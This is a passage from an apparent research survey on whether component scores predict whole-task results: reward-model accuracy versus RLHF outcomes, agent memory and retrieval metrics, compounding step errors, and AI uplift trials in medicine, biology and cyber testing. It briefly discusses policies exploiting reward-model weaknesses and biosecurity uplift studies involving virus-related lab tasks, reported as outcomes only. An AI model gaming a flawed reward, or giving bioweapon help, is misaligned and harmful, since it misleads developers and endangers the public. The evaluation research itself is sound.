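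The update toward the mediocre answer is 26 times as strong because the policy generates that answer much more often. Its probability rises while those of all the other answers, including the best one, fall. Once the policy generates little else, the average reward is close to 0.8, the updates become tiny and training stalls.

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average drops to −0.98, the push on the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and the push on the best answer is 0.020. The policy then moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough initially.

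By the same reasoning, a reward model can make a second kind of harmful error. The familiar kind is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to overoptimization. The second is giving a middling reward to a bad answer that the policy writes often, because training may get stuck there.

The proof concerns a very simple policy and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start of training, it could learn only that one if it got half a point for each, but could learn both if it got a point only for meeting both. In some other cases, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

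They also measured how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, repeating every combination three times, and again used ArmoRM as a proxy for true quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 for every language model and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.55 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Range restriction is unlikely to explain much of this result, since the researchers chose reward models with widely varying scores on RewardBench 2.

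They had measured accuracy under favourable conditions, on the same prompts they used for training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well. Wen and colleagues had seen a milder decline. The correlation between accuracy and PPO results kept falling as they had GPT-4o reword more of the prompts in their accuracy test.

### Proposed predictors

Most proposals for a better predictor are modified versions of accuracy. Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, which raised the rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, again within the margin of error. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest type of prompt predicted human ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any weakness in the reward model, which is plausible,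 but the result comes from the same nine reward models.

Shang and colleagues turned their theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers have rewards below the policy's average, since training will not move the policy towards them. A developer has to sample answers from the policy to find that average, which takes little computation compared with a training run. The measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but it too stayed below 0.4. The researchers suspect that rankings contain too little information for any measure of this kind to predict improvement well.

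When Razin and colleagues averaged accuracy with reward variance, the result had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in true quality, higher than either measure had alone. This makes sense in theory, since variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction. But the correlation is based on the same six reward models, including the artificial one.

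Lai and colleagues examined the reasons that generative reward models give for their choices. In their illustration, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is warm and uses a bulleted list, while the other is clinical. A reward model correctly picks the warm answer, but its stated reason is that the list makes the answer easier to read. If that reason reflects what drives the rewards, a policy trained with them will learn to write lists.

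To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair and judge whether the reward model's reasons matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs for which the model gets both the verdict and the reasons right. On the benchmark HelpSteer3, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

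Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the average performance of the resulting policies, while the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947. Two other benchmarks showed similar gaps. Lai and colleagues do not state how many reward models this covers, but they name seven, including RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a difference that means little with six points. So the contrast between 0.366 and 0.947 mostly shows that the fidelity score identified one very bad reward model that accuracy had missed, which is useful but only a single case.

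Lai and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence with reward models they trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges in two ways, rewarding either any correct verdict or only verdicts with matching reasons.

| Judge | Trained on | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B | Verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
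| 14B | Verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B | Verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At each size, the judges hardly differed in accuracy, but the one with the higher fidelity score produced a policy about two points better. One comparison went slightly the other way, as the untrained 14B judge had a higher fidelity score than the one trained on verdicts (44.5 against 40.1 percent), but its policy averaged 59.1 instead of 59.4. The fidelity score works only for reward models that write out their reasons.

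Another approach is to make the benchmark resemble the task it is meant to predict. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* from pairs of answers that are both accurate and relevant, but only one gives a particular user what that person wants. The best reward model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 75.9 percent on any of the three topics. They report that scores on these pairs predict results in both best-of-N sampling and PPO better than earlier benchmarks for personal preferences do. They also graded the downstream answers by the users' personal criteria, so the benchmark and the task measured nearly the same thing. Matching the benchmark to the task also helped the bias tests that Cao and colleagues adapted to toxicity, and it may be why votes on Chatbot Arena predicted later votes there. A developer who wants to use such a benchmark for another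 purpose, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, would have to check again whether it predicts results for that purpose.

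## Component scores and whole-task success in AI agents

An AI agent uses a trained model for tasks that take many steps, such as researching a question or repairing a program. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools, manages its memory and handles errors. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes how an agent works as a loop:

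1. The agent observes its surroundings, such as a web page or the result of its last action.
2. It retrieves relevant notes from its memory.
3. The model proposes an action, often a call to a tool such as a search engine.
4. Software checks the proposal, for example for missing inputs.
5. The harness carries out the action and updates the memory, and the loop starts again.

Developers can score most parts of this loop separately. Common component scores are:

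- retrieval recall, the share of relevant documents that the agent's searches find
- memory accuracy, the share of the facts an agent should have stored that are in its memory
- tool-call accuracy, the share of calls that use the right tool with the right inputs
- step accuracy, the share of single steps that the agent gets right

The downstream score measures whether the agent completes the whole task, which a correct tool call does not guarantee. In AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones, a messaging task counts as complete only if the intended message appears in the phone's message database.

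### Agent memory

Most tests of agent memory ask the agent questions and grade its answers. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) also inspected the memory itself in *Beyond Downstream QA*. They wrote 30 trajectories, or histories in which facts change, and had language models turn these into 147 documents, some of them irrelevant. In one trajectory, a company runs a 3-terabyte database on its own premises. Later documents report that it is considering two cloud services, then that it has chosen one. Each document contains only the new information, so the memory has to keep the old facts while adding to them.

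After each document, a language model checked how many of the expected facts were in memory. At the end, the system searched its memory and passed the results to a model that answered a question about the trajectory. Another model scored the answer 100 if it was right, 50 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers ran every trajectory 11 times.

Memory accuracy averaged 60.6 percent and question-answering accuracy 48.8 percent. The two differed by more than 15 points in 44 percent of cases. These are the correlations across the 30 trajectories:

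| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rate of missed facts and memory accuracy | −0.84 |
| Rate of missed facts and question-answering accuracy | −0.39 |
| Memory accuracy and question-answering accuracy | 0.55 |

The correlation of −0.84 is unsurprising because both scores count expected facts in the memory. The main difference seems to be that memory accuracy gives half credit for an incomplete fact. The other two correlations show that the state of the memory does not predict the answers very well.

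Toma and colleagues attribute this partly to the answering model, which can hide faults in the memory. Suppose the memory stores the database move as four fragments instead of one current record. If the search returns all four, a capable model can combine them and answer correctly. It may also work out which of two contradictory entries is current. A test based only on answers would then pass a faulty memory, and the fault might appear only when a search missed a fragment.

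However, the results contain few clear cases of this. Question-answering accuracy was at least 5 points higher than memory accuracy in only three of the 30 trajectories. In all three, the memory contained about 37 percent of the expected facts and the answers were partly right. Five other trajectories were supposed to let the model make up for a bad memory, but their memory accuracy averaged 82.2 percent and their question-answering accuracy only 54.5 percent. More often, the memory contained the facts but the search did not find them or the model did not use them. In those cases, judging the memory by the answers would make it look worse than it was.

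The question-answering scores also varied very little. In 16 of the 30 trajectories, the answer was partly right in all 11 runs. Two trajectories, one with high scores on both measures and one with low scores on both, account for much of the correlation. Without them, the correlation between memory accuracy and question-answering accuracy in the published averages drops from 0.55 to 0.24, and the correlation between missed facts and question-answering accuracy weakens from −0.39 to −0.06. A finer grading scale might reveal a stronger link.

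Inspecting the memory helped locate faults. The system chose the correct operation, such as adding, revising or confirming a fact, only 20 percent of the time, which nobody could have learned from its answers. An improved version raised memory accuracy from 57.6 to 61.1 percent, while question-answering accuracy stayed at about 48.5 percent. Toma and colleagues tested only versions of one system, so their study can't show whether memory scores would rank different products correctly.

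### Retrieval and the answers written from it

Agents also search outside sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers often choose the search system by its retrieval score, assuming that better search results lead to better answers.

*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores for search results predict the quality of reports based on them, using 15 search systems and four programs that write reports. Human assessors had listed the pieces of information that a good report on each of 19 topics should contain. The downstream score was the share of these pieces that a report included with a proper citation, as judged by a language model. The researchers gave the search results a relevance score, which is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the list,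 and a coverage score, which is higher when documents add new pieces of information and gives less credit for repetition.

| Report-writing program | Relevance, single topics | Coverage, single topics | Coverage, whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Three queries | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Ten queries | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Repeated rounds of searching | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

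Relevance hardly predicted the quality of a report on a given topic. Ten documents that repeat the same fact may all be relevant, but they give the writer only one piece of information. On a second benchmark, of shorter questions that a single document could often answer, relevance was nearly as good a predictor as coverage.

Search scores were least closely linked to report quality for the program that searched repeatedly. It reads its results, looks for gaps and writes new queries, so it can partly make up for a poor search system. Plain keyword search had a coverage score of 0.35, and one of the better systems scored 0.65. With the repeated-search program, both led to reports with 49 percent of the expected information. With the one-query program, reports had 45 percent using keyword search and 58 percent using the better system.

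Even the correlation of 0.81 depends on including poor search systems. Among the 11 systems with the highest coverage scores, the correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.14. A developer could use the coverage score to rule out weak systems, but not to choose among the good ones.

Other recent results vary widely. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of nearly 0.7 between one retrieval score and human ratings of the answers, but calls it implausible that document relevance alone explains it. In *ANN Search* (2026), lowering recall from 100 to 40 percent changed answer quality by no more than 1.2 percent on three datasets. Recall in that study is the share of the closest matches that a faster, approximate search also finds, so similar passages may often have replaced the missing ones. The study measured quality with BERTScore, which may barely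 change when a single fact is wrong.

### Plausible but irrelevant passages

Most retrieval scores treat all irrelevant passages alike, but some do much more harm than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with instructions to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. A passage's distracting effect is

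1 − P(model declines).

A hard distractor has a score above 0.8, and a weak one has a score below 0.2.

In one example, the small model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again" and was given two passages. The relevant passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception, but the model still gave that film as its answer.

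Across seven open models, adding one hard distractor to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Even a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent, though a weak distractor lowered its accuracy by only 1 point. Better search can also produce harder distractors. When Amiraz and colleagues added a reranker, a second model that reorders search results, the irrelevant passages near the top became more distracting. An irrelevant passage that a good search system ranks highly is also likely to mislead the answering model.

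In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones. Both sets of passages get the same standard retrieval scores, but the models' accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard distractors.

The researchers also made ten sets of five passages for each question and checked whether ranking the sets by retrieval score gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of the resulting answers. For nDCG, a standard retrieval score that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top, the rank correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.75 depending on the model and dataset. Some correlation was inevitable because half the sets had no relevant passage, and the researchers never counted answers based on those sets as correct.

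One proposed score adds credit for relevant passages the model can use and subtracts a smaller amount for distracting ones. It raised the correlation by about 0.10 on average. When five passages per question were chosen using the same information, Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong answers 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent when they were chosen by relevance alone. Correct answers rose only from 78.4 to 80.2 percent, so most of the benefit came from the model declining to answer instead of making a mistake. Calculating the score requires running the answering model on every passage.

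These experiments used open models from 2024 and early 2025. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) notes that distractors often do less harm to newer models. *MUDDLE* (2026) reviews research that found that a distractor's effect depends on how the passage relates to the question, and that some off-topic passages even improve answers.

### Agents that search many times

Research agents choose their own queries and can search dozens of times before they answer. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tested three models with three harnesses, including their own, called CORE. Evidence recall was the share of known relevant documents that the agent found over the whole task. These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents:

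| Model | Harness | Evidence recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 81.5% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenResearcher | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenResearcher | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CORE | 83.2% | 87.1% |
| Tongyi 30B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Tongyi 30B | OpenResearcher | 84.0% | 79.9% |
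| Tongyi 30B | CORE | 85.4% | 80.1% |

For each model, the harness with higher recall also produced more correct answers. This was true in 26 of 27 comparisons across this and two other sets of questions. The exception came from a set of only 57 questions, where one harness produced 13 correct answers and another with slightly lower recall produced 19.

Recall predicted accuracy less well across models. Tongyi 30B with OpenResearcher found slightly more of the evidence than Qwen3.8-27B with CORE, but its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower. After finding a document, a model still has to recognise what matters in it and combine that with other evidence.

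The meaning of a recall score also depends on the collection. On the set of 57 questions, GPT-5.4 with CORE found 20.4 percent of the relevant documents but answered 68.4 percent of the questions correctly. That collection has 553 million documents, with an average of about 117 relevant to each question. Many repeat the same facts, so finding one copy may be enough. On a set based on Wikipedia, with fewer than two relevant documents per question, the same agent had higher recall (57.9 percent) but lower accuracy (51.3 percent).

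Testing the search system alone can also greatly underestimate what an agent will find with it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the 830 questions, used each full question as a single query. The best search system found 47.7 percent of the evidence documents in its first 100 results. GPT-5.4 with CORE found 94.5 percent, using an average of 16.8 searches per question. CORE used a different search system, but much of the gain probably came from the agent splitting up questions and trying again.

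### Errors over many steps

Small differences in component scores can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

P(success) = pⁿ.

To find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

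n = ln s / ln p.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length. With s at one half, the formulas give:

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Two models with step accuracies of 99 and 99.9 percent would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second could complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the horizon keeps growing quickly.

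"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" (Sinha et al., 2025) tested language models on a long but simple task. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have had an 86 percent chance. First-turn accuracy was a bad predictor of success on the whole task because accuracy declined as the task went on.

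Those models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers also tested models that could reason, and measured how many numbers they could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If the formula held exactly, these results would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. A benchmark with a few hundred questions could not reliably tell such models apart. The models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give to agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a project current agents can complete.

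### Correlated errors and recovery

Real agents rarely satisfy the two assumptions behind pⁿ, that errors are independent and that the agent cannot correct them.

Errors cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 99.8 percent on half of its tasks and 98.2 percent on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. Its chances of completing 100 steps without an error are 82 percent on the easier tasks and 16 percent on the harder ones, which average 49 percent. Using the average accuracy for all 100 steps gives only 37 percent. Multiplying average accuracies therefore underestimates the agent's success rate, as it did for the speech translation pipeline that Rayner and colleagues tested in 1994.

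An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, became less accurate when some were wrong. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The researchers suggest that this is because training for correct answers made these models less inclined to continue an existing pattern, or because their reasoning started afresh each turn.

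If a single error ruins the task, these later errors make no difference. They matter when the agent can still recover, because it becomes less reliable after a mistake, just when it needs to correct itself. They also lower average step accuracy, so calculating pⁿ from that average underestimates the chance of an error-free run.

Recovery can matter as much as step accuracy. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the chance that a step ends well is

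p + (1 − p)c.

An agent with a step accuracy of 99 percent that cannot repair its errors completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. If it repairs half its errors, it completes 61 percent, the same as an agent with a step accuracy of 99.5 percent that repairs none. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90 percent. Choosing between agents by step accuracy could therefore mean choosing the one that completes fewer tasks.

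The research agents can answer questions correctly even when some searches fail, because recovering from a failed search usually takes only some time and another query. GPT-5.4 with CORE answered 94.9 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with an average of 16.8 searches. If every search had to succeed, each would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent to reach that accuracy, far higher than the search systems achieved on single queries.

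Fewer experiments directly test whether models recover from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues' task score counts any mistake as a failure, even if the model later corrects it. *LEAD* (2026) examines long puzzles in which models know the plan but make mistakes in carrying it out. Stable performance required dividing the task into smaller parts, and checking a few steps ahead let models correct some errors.

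Using a second model as a checker may help less than developers expect. Amiraz and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to be vulnerable to the same distracting passages, so a checker that reads the same passage may make the same mistake. Some actions cannot be undone. Xu contrasts read-only queries with actions such as making a payment or releasing software, which need more checking beforehand. An agent with the same step accuracy on both kinds of work could do well at research and badly at payments. Recovery also matters in multi-step cyberattack tests, where an agent may be able to retry a failed step.

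### General ability as a predictor

General ability may predict an agent's success better than any single component score. The same model usually writes the queries, chooses the tools, reads the results and looks for mistakes. A better model is likely to do all of these better, so scores on many different tests should rise together. If so, a general benchmark score could predict agent performance without separate tests of each component. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on a bias benchmark tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks, which is one sign of such a general ability.

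The November 2026 results from Vuong and colleagues fit this view. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy with every harness on all three sets of questions. In the published scores for the nine combinations of model and harness, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on the Wikipedia questions and 0.79 with accuracy on the set of 57 questions. In the addition task, larger models in the same family kept going longer, even when their first-turn accuracy was nearly the same. Model size, though only a rough indicator of general ability, was more informative there than the component score.

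This is limited support for forecasting agent performance from general benchmarks. All three sets of questions test research and derive from the same original benchmark, so the scores may share a dependence on research skill rather than general ability. There were only three models, and one was clearly ahead. The order of the other two was less stable. Qwen3.8-27B beat Tongyi 30B, a model trained specifically for research, in six of the nine comparisons and lost in three.

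The harness can also matter more than the choice of model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.8-27B with CORE answered 87.1 percent of questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 with the Tongyi DeepResearch harness answered 84.7 percent. Tongyi 30B answered 62.6 percent with a basic search tool and 80.1 percent with all of CORE. A general benchmark score for the model would be the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the 17.5-point gain.

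## Capability tests and outcomes in medicine, biology and cybersecurity

A model's surroundings matter even more when a person does the work and the model only advises. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe it well and then decide what to do with the reply. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which measure the difference (the uplift) between what people accomplish with an AI system and what similar people accomplish without it. The intrinsic score is how well the model does on a test by itself, and the downstream score is how well its users do. In cybersecurity, agents can act without a person, so researchers compare how agents perform on short exercises with how they perform when attacking whole networks.

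### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

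Three groups each consulted a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before answering. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave every scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
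|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

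The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, and was more likely to name a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one (the share who did divided by the share who did not) were 1.76 times as high (margin of error 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47 percent of the control group would have done so.

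The first three rows of the table show two separate drops in performance. Models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when given the full scenario, largely because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

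The second loss came after the model had given a good suggestion. Models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, barely more than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one, which probably explains some of the gap.

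The models' scores when tested without users did not help to choose between them. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions on its own and the best at mentioning them in conversation. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average, although the margins of error overlap.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the users' results. For the first, they took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models usually scored above the 60 percent pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on questions related to a scenario, but fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right.

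The second test replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. They also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients did one percentage point better at choosing an action in a scenario, real users did only 0.20 to 0.33 points better. For naming conditions, the results showed no relation. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate link, but the results give little support for using simulated patients in place of real people.

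The participants were imagining an illness, and someone who was really ill might describe it more carefully, or less carefully if frightened. The study ran in late 2024, and stronger models have since replaced all three that it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would benefit. The paper also cites two studies, one on reading chest X-rays and one on diagnosis, in which AI alone did better than doctors who had its help.

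### Biology tests and assisted novices

Models outscored experts on many biology tests in 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024. By late 2025, the best model's score was 60 percent higher than the experts' score of 38 percent. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best score was almost 90 percent higher than the experts'. METR (2026), an evaluation group, reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

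These results raised the concern that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much models help novices with computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had programming experience, were either given AI throughout or worked without it. Everyone could use the internet, and those working with AI could choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

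Access to AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent across eight benchmarks. The paper reports that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them.

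As in the medical study, people often did worse than the model they were using. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3 percent, while the best model alone scored 49.2 percent. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI beat the best model, 27.8 percent to 21.1 percent. But some participants had found those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early. AI did not help on one task, designing a virology experiment, probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53.4 percent on that task with AI and 58.2 percent without it.

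AISI found a similar benefit in written plans. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those who had only the internet. AISI tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring identified workable ones. But the comparison measured only whether non-experts could write a plan, not whether they could carry it out.

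### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

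The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Each P value in the table is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI made no difference.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

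The AI group did not do better on the main outcome, which surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent.

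The trial had only nine successes, so the margin of error on the ratio between the two groups' success rates is wide. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. But if the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, as forecasters expected, a result as low as 4 out of 77 would have been extremely unlikely. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent. AI therefore did not make the whole sequence easy for these novices, but it may have doubled a small chance of success.

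Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, much higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, though the evidence would be stronger if the analysis had been planned in advance.

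AI seems to have helped most with getting started and following standard procedures. In the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. In the DNA assembly task, however, models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language. They would notice many wrong answers, while a novice may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

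People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. By contrast, AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Neither finding alone is strong evidence about uplift, because more determined people may both ask more questions and try harder, and people who are stuck may also ask more questions.

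The trial may be a poor guide to what a determined person could do. The organisers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In METR's account, one of the trial's authors warns that trials may underestimate what people could do after months of learning to use a model, or with tools that others build around it.

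An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave ten employees without laboratory experience either a reasoning model or only the internet. The sample was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

AI could also help experts. In its 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders did not consider any plan fully workable. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the model introduced a novel mechanism. The companies set up the experiment themselves, so the result did not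 depend on a beginner asking the right questions. This suggests that a weak result with novices can understate what the same generation of models can contribute to skilled work.

The trial's result was also out of date almost immediately, because companies released four new frontier models while it was running. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reached participants only in the last weeks, so the trial mostly measured older models. Even so, when Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about repeating the trial with newer models, the median prediction for the AI group was only 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The same forecasters had been far too optimistic about AI the first time and may have overcorrected.

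Cost is less of an obstacle to repeating such trials than one might expect. METR puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. But the trial took four people more than a year, while a benchmark can be rerun on every new model.

### Isolated exercises and simulated networks

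The usual component test in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these exercises by the experience a person would need to solve them. It also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must complete a long series of steps without help.

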